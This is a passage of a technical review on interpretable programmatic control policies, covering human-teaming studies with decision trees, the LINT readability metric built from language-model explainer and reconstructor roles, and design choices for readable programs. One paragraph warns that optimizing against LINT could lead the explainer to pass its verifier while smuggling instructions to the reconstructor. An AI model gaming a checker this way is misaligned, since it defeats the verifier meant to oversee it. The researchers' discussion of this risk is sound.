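The researchers trained the trees with 256 leaves, then removed every test whose outcome was already settled by earlier tests or by the possible values of a feature. This left two leaves for Forced Coordination and three for Optional Collaboration, without changing the trees' behaviour. Each leaf contained probabilities for several actions instead of a single action, so even someone who had memorized the tree could not always predict what the teammate would do next.

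The trees were also worse at the game than the networks. These were their average scores with simulated partners, before any participant played with them:

| Kitchen | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

In Optional Collaboration, a hand-written strategy in which the cooks worked separately scored 306, and one in which they shared ingredients scored 408. The tree teammate therefore started well below what two simple programs could achieve.

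The five groups make it possible to separate the effects of seeing a policy, changing it and having a better teammate. The table compares the best score each person reached in the four rounds:

| Effect | Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the tree | View vs hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Editing it as well | Edit vs view | No significant difference | Edit better (p < 0.05) |
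| Different teammate, policy not shown | Network vs hidden | Network better (p < 0.05) | Network better (p < 0.001) |
| Editable tree or network | Edit vs network | Network better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |

Seeing the tree made no detectable difference, and distraction can't explain this, because people looked at the tree between rounds. They may have had little to learn from it, since a policy with one or two tests is easy to pick up from a round of play. Knowing that a teammate is weak also doesn't make the teammate stronger. But the study could have missed a useful effect. With ten people per group, a difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for even a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

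Editing did help in Optional Collaboration. The edit group beat all three other groups with tree teammates, and its scores improved significantly from the first round to the last. In the last round, where participants had been told to maximize their score, it still beat the view group, but its lead over the hidden group was no longer significant.

The benefit didn't necessarily come from reading the tree. People could expand it to as many as 16 leaves, so most of the final policy could be their own work. They also had unlimited time to edit, so they could think about the game for longer than people who only viewed the tree or waited. To separate these effects, researchers could give each edited tree to a new participant who hadn't worked on it. If the new team did equally well, the better policy would explain the gain. If it did worse, some of the gain must have come from making the edits.

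Having the policy update itself is not enough either. After each round, the self-updating trees learned for five minutes from a model of how the person had played, and kept the old policy if the new one did worse in simulation. This group's scores also improved over the rounds in Optional Collaboration, but its best scores were significantly lower than the edit group's.

The network's advantage is weak evidence that trees make bad teammates in general. The researchers trained the network with a population of 96 partners of varying skill, but trained each tree with a single partner. This may explain some of the difference, since a human player is likely to do things that a single partner never did. Training both with the same partners would make the comparison fairer.

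The averages don't show the large differences between people. In the third and fourth rounds of Forced Coordination, several members of the edit group outscored everyone in the network group, although the network group did better overall. Some people rated the editing interface's usability above 75, while others rated it below 35.

Paleja and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, while experience with games made no significant difference to last-round scores. The reported tests cover all five groups, including two that never saw a tree, so they don't show that these people improved more because they read the trees more easily. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect an engineering background or skill at planning, which could help with any teammate. It also differs from expertise in the Minecraft study, where experts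 were people who built quickly.

Ratings followed performance more closely in Optional Collaboration than in Minecraft. People generally gave higher ratings to teammates that scored more, and the edit and network groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings.

### Other ways to improve a team

Later work has also improved teams without requiring anyone to read a policy. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) trained an agent to steer its team towards useful strategies. Ten people played with it one-to-one, and another 20 played in pairs alongside it. In settings that required close coordination, teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with other trained agents. This agrees with the Overcooked result that a more skilled teammate helps even when its policy is hidden.

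Giving an agent rules doesn't guarantee a better team. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) tested an agent with rules modelled on human decisions against agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. The rule-based agent behaved most like a person, but participants did about as well with the trained agents. The study compared the agents' behaviour and didn't test whether people could read the rules.

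Software can also use a readable format. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an automated process reviewed an Overcooked agent's policy tree and found a branch that could make the agent pick up a dish too early, when it could still be helping to fill the pots. Refining the tree raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7, which shows that explicit branches can make a policy easier to improve. The agent's partner was a program trained to imitate human players, so the test doesn't show whether a human teammate would benefit from seeing the branches.

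The attention problem is more pressing with physical robots, because a supervisor may have to watch the robot while doing something else. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a navigating robot learns when to alert its operator. The study was designed to compare this with alerts at a fixed threshold, using novices and a real robot, and to measure team performance and workload. The operator reacts to alerts and doesn't have to study a policy, so even a clear success would not show that readable policies help. But it would suggest that the robot could display the relevant branch of its tree only when it needs help.

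None of these studies repeats the comparison between seeing and not seeing a teammate's tree. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out a tree's actions in Ms. Pac-Man, but they weren't playing alongside it. The Minecraft and Overcooked experiments share several researchers, so an independent replication of either would be valuable.

### Larger policies and longer partnerships

The trees in both experiments were much smaller than most of the policies described in earlier sections. A larger tree would take longer to read, which would make it less useful during a task. But a complicated agent is harder to learn by watching, so its tree might contain more that the person doesn't already know. Neither study varied the size of the tree, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

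Working with the robot for longer could also change the results in either direction. The Minecraft players built the house only three times with the robot, and the Overcooked sessions lasted about 71 minutes on average. Someone who works with the same robot for months could study its policy once, then do thousands of tasks without looking at it again. But after a few weeks they might know its habits well enough not to need the tree, unless the robot did something unusual.

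Both studies also took place in games, mostly with students, and a mistake lost them only points or time. The Minecraft robot could teleport when it got stuck. In a factory, a person might look at the policy mainly to avoid being hit. If each look took four seconds and one look in a thousand prevented a collision, the person would spend a little over an hour reading for each collision avoided. Most people would consider that worthwhile, even though the display would slow the work.

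## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Participants in these studies often have to learn a new language or game before they can answer questions about a program. This makes it impractical to compare hundreds of programs with human readers, so some researchers use a language model instead. Bashir and colleagues designed the LINT score ("LLM-based interpretability") to do this and checked it against the answers of their 93 students. LINT ranked the programs in roughly the same order as the students did, but the check covered only nine programs, and counting lines does about as well.

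### From program to description and back

LINT rests on the assumption that if a program is readable, one reader can describe what it does and another can rebuild it from the description. Language models play both readers. Each run has four steps:

1. The *explainer* receives the program and a guide to its programming language. It writes an explanation in everyday English, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
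2. The *verifier*, a second model, checks whether the explanation follows these rules. If not, the explainer tries again.
3. The *reconstructor*, a third model, receives the explanation and the language guide, but not the program, and writes a new program.
4. The researchers run both programs and compare what they do.

Without the rules, the explainer could dictate the program to the reconstructor, or even list every weight of a neural network for it to copy. Bashir and colleagues expect networks to score low under the rules, but they didn't test any.

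They compare the original program π with the rebuilt program π′ in two ways:

```
action agreement  = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[π(s) = π′(s)]         over all states s in S
return difference = (1/|I|) × Σ |R(π, i) − R(π′, i)|    over all starting states i in I
```

S is the set of states that the original program visits. The term 1[π(s) = π′(s)] equals 1 when both programs choose the same action and 0 otherwise. R(π, i) is the reward that program π earns from starting state i. Two programs that behave identically have an agreement of 1 and a return difference of 0. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Bashir and colleagues repeat the process five or ten times and average the results. All their experiments used GPT-4.

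Their example is the Maze program, which follows the wall on the robot's right until it finds a marker. According to GPT-4's explanation, Karel turns right whenever the way to the right is clear. Otherwise it turns left until the way ahead is clear, then moves forward. From this, the reconstructor wrote:

```
1   while not marker_present:
2       if right_is_clear:
3           turn_right
4           move
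5       else:
6           if front_is_clear:
7               move
8           else:
9               turn_left
```

The rebuilt program has a different structure, but the robot does the same things. Only one case needs checking, when there are walls both ahead and to the right. The original program keeps turning left in an inner loop until the way is clear. The rebuilt program turns left once and goes back to line 1. The wall that was ahead is now on the robot's right, so the test in line 2 fails again and the robot checks the way ahead, just as in the original. This run therefore got a perfect score.

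Other runs went less well. The Maze program averaged an action agreement of 0.626 and a return difference of 0.570. The reward in this task is 1 for finding the marker and 0 otherwise, so the rebuilt programs had a different outcome from the original more than half the time. Even so, only one of the five Karel programs scored higher.

The explanation also restates the code's tests and actions in order and never mentions the simple rule of following the wall.

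LINT's score depends only on how the rebuilt program behaves, not on the language model's probabilities. Kohler and colleagues (2025) are therefore mistaken when they describe it as using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts a text word by word. Their other objection, that querying language models is inefficient in large experiments, is reasonable, since five runs of LINT on each of their 40,000 policies would take at least 600,000 calls to a model.

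### Scores for padded programs

Bashir and colleagues first tested whether the score falls when they add dead code, at two levels of padding. They used 20 MicroRTS programs and five Karel programs:

| Measure | Original | Light padding | Heavy padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS, action agreement | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| Karel, action agreement | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| MicroRTS, return difference | 0.880 | 0.951 | 1.031 |
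| Karel, return difference | 0.750 | 1.026 | 1.071 |

The scores got worse at every step, and every change was significant except the one from light to heavy padding in Karel's return difference. That measure had almost reached its limit. Rewards run from 0 to 1 in four of the Karel tasks and from −1 to 1 in the fifth, so the average return difference can't exceed 1.2.

Two programs, StairClimber and Maze, must account for more than nine-tenths of the drop in agreement on Karel. Before any padding, their agreements were 0.932 and 0.626. FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff started at 0.012, 0.016 and 0.046, so they could hardly fall further.

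The MicroRTS result has a broader base, but an agreement of 0.721 is not high for this game. The earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, also compared each original with a different program picked at random from the same set, and these pairs agreed on 73.3% of actions. Workers spend much of a match collecting resources, so even different strategies often choose the same action. The two versions used different samples of programs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-4's average reconstruction may have been no closer to the original than another program from the same source.

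The earlier version reported much higher agreement, 0.945, for its unpadded programs, largely because it kept the best of five reconstructions instead of averaging them. With heavy padding, even the best of five agreed on 73.2% of actions, about the same as the random pairs.

### Do the scores match the students' answers?

Bashir and colleagues next compared the scores with the students' ratings and video answers. They also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 rated each program directly from 0 to 1. These were the correlations:

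| Method | Language | With ratings | With video answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINT | Karel | 0.447 | 0.204 |
| LINT | MicroRTS | 0.278 | 0.126 |
| Direct rating | Karel | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Direct rating | MicroRTS | −0.16 | −0.07 |

All four LINT correlations were significant (p < 0.05). They look weak partly because each student's answer counts as a separate data point. (Counting the roughly 160 Karel answers this way reproduces the 0.204 from the published averages.) Students disagree about the same program, and a score for the program can't predict which students will answer correctly. LINT did fairly well, given that even a score equal to the exact share of correct answers for each program would reach only about 0.31 in Karel and 0.15 in MicroRTS.

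The p-values, however, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The roughly 160 answers are about only five Karel programs, so there are only five LINT scores. At most, the tests show that new students would respond similarly to the same programs, but a useful metric has to work for new programs.

A fairer approach is to rank the programs by the students' average answers and measure how well LINT reproduces that order. The table shows the results, based on the published averages, for LINT and for a ranking from the fewest lines to the most. A value of 1 means the ranking is identical to the students'.

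| Students' order | LINT | Fewest lines first |
|---|---|---|
| Karel, ratings | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Karel, video answers | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MicroRTS, ratings | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MicroRTS, video answers | 1.00 | 0.89 |

LINT's scores agree well with the students' ratings, but so do line counts, which are free. High agreement can also easily arise by chance with only five programs, since five of the 120 possible orderings would match the students' ratings at least as well as LINT did. A study would need about 30 programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

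LINT does better than line counts on the C programs. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs and none of the ten entries from the contest for unreadable code, but these two groups are very easy to tell apart.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that LINT is less reliable for smaller differences. They write that it detected the effect of padding on both MicroRTS programs in the student study. The score fell clearly for the second program, from 0.835 to 0.695, but the first program's drop, from 0.754 to 0.712, is within the variation between runs.

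### When the score is close to zero

The lowest Karel scores don't seem to measure poor understanding. A program that chose randomly among Karel's five actions would agree with the original about 20% of the time, but FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff all scored below 5%.

The way the programs are compared may be one reason. A Karel program's next action depends on which line it has reached, so the comparison probably has to go through the two programs step by step. If so, a small delay can greatly lower the score. StairClimber, for instance, repeats four actions: turn left, move, turn right, move. If a rebuilt program wastes one action before repeating the same four, its actions never line up with the original's, and the agreement is zero even though the robot climbs the same stairs.

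Some rebuilt programs may also have failed to run. The reconstructor's instructions include repeated warnings about missing spaces and misplaced brackets, and list some of these as common mistakes. A person who understood the program perfectly could make the same mistakes when writing it out.

Whatever the cause, a score near zero doesn't mean that nobody understands the program. LINT scores FourCorners and Seeder as almost completely unreadable, but more than half of the students chose the right video for each, perhaps with some lucky guesses.

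A score can also be too high. The first Karel program in this report cleans a corridor but leaves the marker in the last cell. Suppose the corridor has ten cells with a marker in each, and the explainer wrongly writes that the robot collects every marker. The original program takes 19 actions: nine pick-ups, nine moves and a left turn. A program rebuilt from the wrong explanation would differ only in its last action, picking up the last marker instead of turning. The two programs would agree on 18 of 19 actions, or 95%, although the explanation missed the original program's only fault.

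Bashir describes a related problem in her thesis. A sorting program might be easy to read but contain a bug that makes it fail every test. The method would give it a score of 0 and wrongly label it unreadable.

### How much does the explanation contribute?

GPT-4 might rebuild a program from what it already knows about the game rather than from the explanation. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* tested this by asking GPT-4 to write a program that plays well on the same MicroRTS map, without showing it an explanation. The best of five attempts agreed with the original program on 34% of actions, compared with 94% when GPT-4 had the explanation, so most of the match depends on the explanation.

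The reconstructor's prior knowledge can still fill gaps in an explanation. The Maze explanation doesn't make clear whether the robot steps forward after a right turn. The reconstructor assumed that it does, which is correct, but anyone would expect that of a robot exploring a maze. In the C tests, the programs solved classic problems such as calculating factorials. GPT-4 can write a factorial program when told only that the original calculates factorials.

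The prompts also give the two models a shared way to encode loops. The MicroRTS language gives priority to orders in inner loops. The explainer must not use the word "nested", but its prompt lists how loops correspond to priorities and tells it to describe the orders by priority. The reconstructor's prompt contains nearly the same list, so the reconstructor can turn the priorities back into loops. An explanation can therefore preserve the program's structure without jargon.

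This makes the explanations less like what one person would say to another. The explainer is prompted to write a text from which another language model can rewrite the program. The explanations have no length limit, and one published example uses more than 200 words for a ten-line program. Asking people to predict the agent's actions from the explanations would show whether the text helps human readers, but the study didn't do this.

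The behaviour comparison can miss mistakes in a different way. In the rebuilt version of that ten-line program, training workers no longer has top priority. The rebuilt program still got a perfect score, because early in the game the player can't afford anything that would compete with the workers. Someone who misunderstood the priorities could therefore score as well as someone who understood them, if both understandings lead to the same actions in every test state.

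Bashir and colleagues warn against having an algorithm search for programs that score well on LINT. They fear that the explainer would learn to ignore the rules and produce text that only the reconstructor could use. The shared code for loops shows how a text can pass the verifier and still carry instructions, even when nobody is optimizing the score.

### Asking a model for a rating

Asking GPT-4 to rate the programs directly is much simpler, but it worked badly. GPT-4 rated the padded version of the first MicroRTS program 0.64 and the original 0.39. For the second program, it rated the padded version 0.75 and the original 0.68. The students preferred the original in both cases.

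The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Bashir and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how clear the program's behaviour is, especially its "decision-making and strategic planning". The padding is mostly extra conditions, which may have looked like careful planning. They conclude that a model's judgement is useful only after it has put the program into words and rebuilt it, but they tested only one model and one style of prompt.

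Newer models are better at noticing when code becomes harder to read. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) made 13 kinds of change to ordinary software, each meant to reduce its readability. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the changed code less readable in about 95% of the Java examples and 93% of the Python examples. The test didn't compare the model's ratings with people's or include policy code. Wang and Barr also report that GPT-6.1 overrates code with subtle defects because it relies on a high-level summary. That would be a serious weakness in judging policies, where one wrong cutoff in an otherwise tidy tree can make a robot fail.

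Their own method uses language models as measuring instruments, relying partly on *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p for text to which the model gave probability p. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The method measures the surprisal of names, constants and assigned values separately, then combines the results with features such as the length of the longest line. Across six collections with 1,100 pieces of code, its scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.63 with people's ratings, roughly 0.1 higher than the strongest competing method's.

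This is closer to a perplexity measure than LINT, which Kohler and colleagues thought was one. Wang and Barr measure each kind of element separately because, in earlier work they cite, a single total for a whole file predicted judgements of maintainability less well than a line count did.

It isn't clear that surprisal would work for policies. An odd cutoff such as −17.5 in the fertilizer program would have high surprisal and would also puzzle a reader, so the measure would probably be accurate there. But a model trained on little code in the MicroRTS language might assign high surprisal to every line, including orders that students understood after a short tutorial. Because the method predicts ratings, it estimates only perceived interpretability.

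Repeated ratings from a model can vary too. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports some variation in about 9% to 15% of cases and calls for further work comparing model ratings with human ones.

### Models as simulated participants

A model could also take a person's place in a study by reading each program, answering the same questions about it and rating it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers do this by assigning the model a persona, such as a senior developer. This could be a cheap way to find confusing questions before recruiting participants.

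Conclusions about people are much harder to justify from such a study. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that researchers have to show that a model's answers correspond to people's. The answers also depend on the persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format. In the Karel study, for example, a simulated student might choose a different video just because the options appeared in a different order.

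A single simulated reader also hides the differences between people. The published confidence intervals imply that the students' ratings of any one Karel program had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025), which compares GPT-4o's labels with each developer's own, notes that a general model gives each piece of code one label, so it can't match both developers when two disagree.

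*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely simulated answers match real ones. It compared Llama 3.1 70B with Centaur, a version of it that other researchers had trained further on people's behaviour in 160 psychology experiments. Both models predicted how participants had responded in nine published studies of program comprehension. The tasks included working out a program's output, rating its readability and finding syntax errors.

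Centaur predicted the participants' answers more accurately than Llama did. Centaur also benefited more from information about the task and depended less on seeing earlier answers. Lehmen and colleagues take this as evidence that Centaur was modelling how people understand programs, not just reproducing general habits such as favouring the middle of a rating scale.

Centaur's additional training used fairly simple tasks, such as memory tests, and was not about programming. The result therefore suggests that a model can become a better stand-in for programmers without becoming a better programmer. But none of the nine studies was about policies, and Lehmen and colleagues found suitable data for only those nine after starting from 95 articles. Checking a simulated reader of policy programs would therefore probably require new experiments with people.

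### Would a stronger model be a better stand-in?

LINT scores can differ between programs only if the models make mistakes. A perfect explainer and reconstructor would give every program a score of 1, including the padded ones, because they would correctly treat dead code as having no effect. Seeder would also score 1 because they would work out where the robot goes, even though the students gave that program their lowest rating. Scores from such models would be useless for predicting where people get confused.

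GPT-4 probably understands Karel programs less well than people do, since it failed almost completely on programs that many students seem to have partly understood. A somewhat stronger model might therefore match people better, but a much stronger one might match them worse.

In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, useless lines seem to have lowered agreement less for programs in a more familiar language. Java is far more common than the MicroRTS language, so GPT-4's training data presumably contained much more of it. With 71 useless lines added, the average agreement for ten handwritten Java programs fell only from 0.98 to 0.85. For the synthesized MicroRTS programs, 23 useless lines lowered it from 0.945 to 0.732. But familiarity isn't the only possible explanation, because people had written the Java programs, which may also have been longer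 to begin with.

No one appears to have published a rerun of LINT with a model from 2025 or 2026. In her 2024 thesis, Bashir suggested trying other models and expected similar results. The most useful rerun would test several models of different strengths on the same programs and check which one's answers are closest to people's. It would need new programs, because the first LINT paper has been online since October 2023. As Bashir notes, the training data of any model trained after that date may include the paper's explanations and reconstructions.

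Telling a strong model to read like a beginner might not be enough, since it would still have all its knowledge. Training it on people's answers, as with Centaur, seems more promising. Researchers should also consider how long people take, because complexity affected time more reliably than error rate in the classifier experiments, and LINT measures only the end result. If a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, the number of words it writes is a possible substitute for time, and researchers can compare that number for each program with the minutes people need.

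## What makes synthesized programs easier to read?

The algorithms that produce policy programs mostly maximize reward, but their designers decide what the programs may contain. A designer can limit a program's size, restrict the conditions it tests, remove parts that do nothing, name the remaining parts, or have a language model write the program. Papers usually report how these choices affect reward, but seldom whether they make the program easier to read.

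### Limiting the size

INTERPRETER, the distillation algorithm of Kohler and colleagues, limits the number of leaves in each tree it learns. Each run produces ten trees, adding 10,000 steps of play to the data for each, and keeps the tree that earns the most reward.

The size limit reduces reward more on some tasks than on others. Programs with 16 nodes beat the network on classic control tasks and on three of the eight Atari games. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat it on six of the eight. Kohler and colleagues call the scores on the other two comparable, although they report that no program of this size matched the network at Tennis. On the simulated robot tasks, the programs matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Hopper or Walker2d.

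A limit on the number of leaves still allows long paths, and path length was a better predictor than leaf count of how long people took to classify an animal. A designer who wants individual actions to be easy to trace should therefore limit depth too.

Bastani and colleagues reported that their weighting of high-stakes states also makes trees smaller. But on Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weighting.

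The classifier experiments suggest that smaller programs save people time. The survey of 19 practitioners included only one INTERPRETER program, so it can't show how much the size limit contributed to the ratings.

### Getting more from a small tree

INTERPRETER builds its trees with CART, a *greedy* algorithm. CART works down from the top of the tree, choosing at each point the test that best separates the recorded actions, and never reconsiders a choice. The resulting tree can contain unnecessary tests. Suppose a cleaning robot should turn when exactly one of its two side sensors detects a wall. Neither sensor alone predicts whether the robot should turn, so a greedy learner may test the battery level first if it correlates slightly with turning in the data. It then needs three more tests under each branch, for a total of seven. An *optimal* learner compares whole trees and finds one with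 only three tests.

An optimal tree fits the recorded actions at least as well as a greedy tree of the same size, so it need not reduce reward, though finding it takes longer. Kohler and colleagues suggested better tree learners as a next step but did not test any. The benefit to readers may be smaller than "optimal" implies, since Izza and colleagues found that more than half of the paths in published "optimal sparse" trees were redundant.

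A designer can also allow more powerful tests. INTERPRETER can test the difference between any two features as well as single features. If a paddle and a ball can each be at ten heights, a tree needs at least 18 single-feature tests to decide whether the ball is higher, but only one test if it can subtract one height from the other.

Allowing tests that use more than one feature made a large difference to the reward. On the Atari games, no tree with one-feature tests came close to the network's reward, even with many nodes. However, with p features, building a tree takes about p + 1 times as long as it does with one-feature tests.

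Kohler and colleagues did not separately test whether readers can follow these differences, and some are hard to understand. Their Pong program, for example, subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position. A designer could allow only differences between quantities of the same kind, such as two heights or two speeds. That would rule out some of the strangest tests but could reduce reward by an unknown amount.

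### Removing idle features

Some features never change during a game, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. INTERPRETER removes these before it builds a tree. This removes no features in Tennis, but in Seaquest it reduces the number of features from 172 to 54 and the number of possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431.

Kohler and colleagues report a substantial gain in reward from removing features. Part of that gain comes from Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the learner ran out of memory without this step and they recorded the failures as random play. For these games, the comparison shows that removing features lets the learner run, but not that it produces better programs.

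Removing idle features could make a program easier or harder to read. A shorter list of variables is easier to learn, and the program can't contain a comparison with something irrelevant that never moves. But readers may need a fixed object to understand a number. INTERPRETER removes the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, so a test that could have compared the player's position with the ladder's must use a bare cutoff, such as `player.x < 0.37`. Both tests give the same answer as long as the ladder stays put, but readers can't tell from the cutoff where 0.37 comes from. A designer could remove idle features for training and put the relevant ones back when printing the program.

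### Removing tests and lines that do nothing

Simplifying a program without changing its behaviour doesn't reduce its reward, and it can make the program much smaller, as it did with the Overcooked trees of Paleja and colleagues. It's also one of the few choices with some evidence from human readers, because students rated programs lower when Bashir and colleagues added dead code.

In this invented policy for a paddle, `offset` is how far the ball is above the paddle, and `coming` is true when the ball is moving towards it.

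```
if coming:
    if offset > 0.1:
        if offset > 0: up
        else:          stay
    else:
        if offset < -0.1: down
        else:             stay
else:
    if offset > 0.1: stay
    else:            stay
```

The simplification takes three steps:

1. Delete the test `offset > 0`. The program reaches it only when the offset is above 0.1, so it always succeeds.
2. Merge the last two branches, which both choose "stay".
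3. Move the case where the ball isn't coming to the top, and write the rest as a rule list.

The result is:

```
if not coming:          stay
else if offset > 0.1:   up
else if offset < -0.1:  down
else:                   stay
```

To count the tests per action, suppose the ball is approaching the paddle half of the time, and that an approaching ball is equally often above the paddle, below it or level with it.

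| Version | Lines | Depth | Average tests per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 | 2.50 |
| After step 1 | 8 | 3 | 2.33 |
| After step 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.83 |
| After step 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.83 |

The first two steps save the reader work. The third removes the indentation, but the reader still makes the same tests. It might even do harm, because readers of a rule list often forget the exclusions from earlier rules. An alternative for the third step is to write out the full conditions:

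```
up    if coming and offset > 0.1
down  if coming and offset < -0.1
stay  otherwise
```

Now a reader can see when the paddle moves up without looking at another line. But checking the rules one by one takes four comparisons instead of three when the ball is level. Which version is better depends on whether people need to describe the policy or trace single actions.

INTERPRETER also merges branches, joining their conditions with "and". Kohler and colleagues say this helps readers mainly by gathering the conditions for an action in one place. But their example seems to contain a mistake. The original code returns "NOOP" (do nothing) in two cases and "UP" in the third, while the merged version returns "UP" in all three. Software can catch such mistakes by comparing the two versions in every situation. The paddle example has only eight, because the ball is either coming or not, and the cutoffs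 −0.1, 0 and 0.1 create four ranges.

### Rounding the constants

Algorithms do not inherently favor round numbers. Abdollahi and colleagues leave the constants blank during their search, then fill them in with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which values to try next. It looks for the values that make the program agree most often with a neural network, so it would choose 0.4837 over 0.5 if that made the program match one more of the network's actions.

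A designer can often round a cutoff in a decision tree without changing any recorded decision, because CART puts the cutoff halfway between two recorded values and it can move anywhere within that gap. For example, the fertilizer program's cutoff of −17.5 separates −18 from −17. Since the test is "less than", rounding the cutoff to −17 changes no decisions as long as the values are whole numbers. Rounding it to −18 would delay the second and third doses by a day.

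Outside such a gap, the designer has to rerun the policy and measure the reward. In a policy that acts repeatedly, a slightly different cutoff can lead to states the data never covered.

Rounding also doesn't explain what a number means, so −17 is as puzzling to a farmer as −17.5. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, list unexplained constants, or "magic values", among nine common readability problems in code. A name such as `safe_distance` addresses that problem more directly than rounding does. A study could separate the effects of rounding and naming by giving people the same policy with raw, rounded or named numbers.

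### Conditions with familiar names

Karel programs contain conditions such as `front_is_clear`, so the reader doesn't have to work out where the robot is relative to the walls. A domain-specific language can include similar conditions for other tasks, such as "enemy in range" or "low on fuel".

The language affects which programs the search can find. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) explain in *LILO* that leaving out an important building block can make a task unsolvable, while including too many can make the search impractical. The choice of language can therefore raise or lower reward, and someone has to design it.

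The survey by Kohler and colleagues shows that named functions aren't enough to get good ratings. The long list of numerical rules used named functions for distances and trajectories, but combined them with four-digit decimals. The set of logic rules, the runner-up to INTERPRETER, used concepts that people had designed, but it played worse. Since the policies also differed in length and form, the survey can't show how much the named concepts helped.

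### Learning reusable subroutines

An algorithm can learn the building blocks, so people don't have to choose them all in advance. It finds fragments that occur in many programs and turns each into a subroutine. An earlier system, DreamCoder, took more than two months of processor time to do this for a single domain, and to read the result, people needed some knowledge of lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions.

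LILO repeats three steps. First, a language model and a conventional search algorithm try to solve a set of programming tasks. Next, a compression algorithm called Stitch looks for the fragment f that minimizes

```
length of f + total length of all programs rewritten to use f
```

Finally, a language model sees examples of how the programs use each new subroutine, and writes a name and a description for it.

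In a string-editing domain, Stitch found the expression "a or e or i or o or u" in many solutions. The language model named it `vowel_regex`, and later subroutines could define a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel. The expression has nine symbols, five letters and four "or"s, so writing it out in four programs takes 36 symbols. Defining it once as a subroutine and using one symbol for each of the four calls takes 13.

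Grand and colleagues tested the value of the names on a language model. The table shows the average share of new tasks that it solved without help from the conventional search:

| What the language model had | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subroutines | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Subroutines with numbers for names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Subroutines with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

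Subroutines called "fn_42" or "fn_43" made the model worse at programming, and giving them meaningful names only partly reversed this. The subroutines were more useful when the conventional search ran too. The complete system solved 49.0% of drawing tasks, compared with 37.8% for the same two searches without a library, although results varied widely between runs. In the other two domains, the library changed the result by less than one percentage point.

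These tasks aren't control policies, and the reader in the experiment was a language model, so people may respond differently to subroutines. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, readers were slower when a concept used in two places had a separate definition. Compression would still create that definition for a nine-symbol concept, because defining it once and referring to it twice takes 9 + 2 = 11 symbols, while writing it out twice takes 18. A designer who wants to help people might therefore require more uses before creating a subroutine, or accept only fragments with an obvious name, such as "x holds an end of the other diagonal" for the repeated tests in the tic-tac-toe tree.

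### Choosing among equally good programs

A search may find several programs with the same reward. Picking the most readable one would not lower the reward, but many algorithms discard the alternatives. Abdollahi and colleagues' search keeps only the first of several equivalent programs, so it discards a slightly longer but clearer version. INTERPRETER keeps whichever of its ten trees earns the most reward, even if another is much simpler and nearly as good.

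Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that programs written for the same task differ enough in readability for choosing among them to help. They had five language models solve ordinary programming tasks and scored the readability of the answers with a statistical model. On tasks from real software projects, a typical answer scored higher than the human-written version 57% of the time, while the highest-scoring of the five answers did so in 405 of 500 cases, or 81%. On programming puzzles, the share rose from 51% for a typical answer to 66% for the highest-scoring one.

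The gain for human readers is probably smaller than the measured gain. Ye and colleagues used the same score to choose a program and to compare it with the human-written code, so an error in a program's favour could both get it chosen and inflate its measured gain. Their scoring model matched people's judgements of "readable" or "not readable" for about three-quarters of a standard set of code samples.

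Another difficulty is that policies with the same average reward can behave differently. One lander program might crash in high winds, and another when it approaches from the left. The designer should compare how the candidates fail before choosing the more readable one. Reward estimates are also noisy, so it makes sense to consider every program whose reward is within the margin of error of the best.

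### Policies written by language models

Several recent systems have a language model write the policy in an ordinary programming language, complete with names and comments. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, start with a pool of programs. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly sees some of them, along with images of how they behave, and writes a new version. The pool keeps the 16 best. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, use GPT-4o in a similar way, giving it statistics on how each program fails. Both teams compare their programs with neural networks trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

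| Study | Measure | Program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | LunarLander, test score | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Hu and colleagues | Car racing, test score | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | LunarLander, average reward | 143.6 | 214 |
| Guo and colleagues | LunarLander, successful landings | 70% | 60% |

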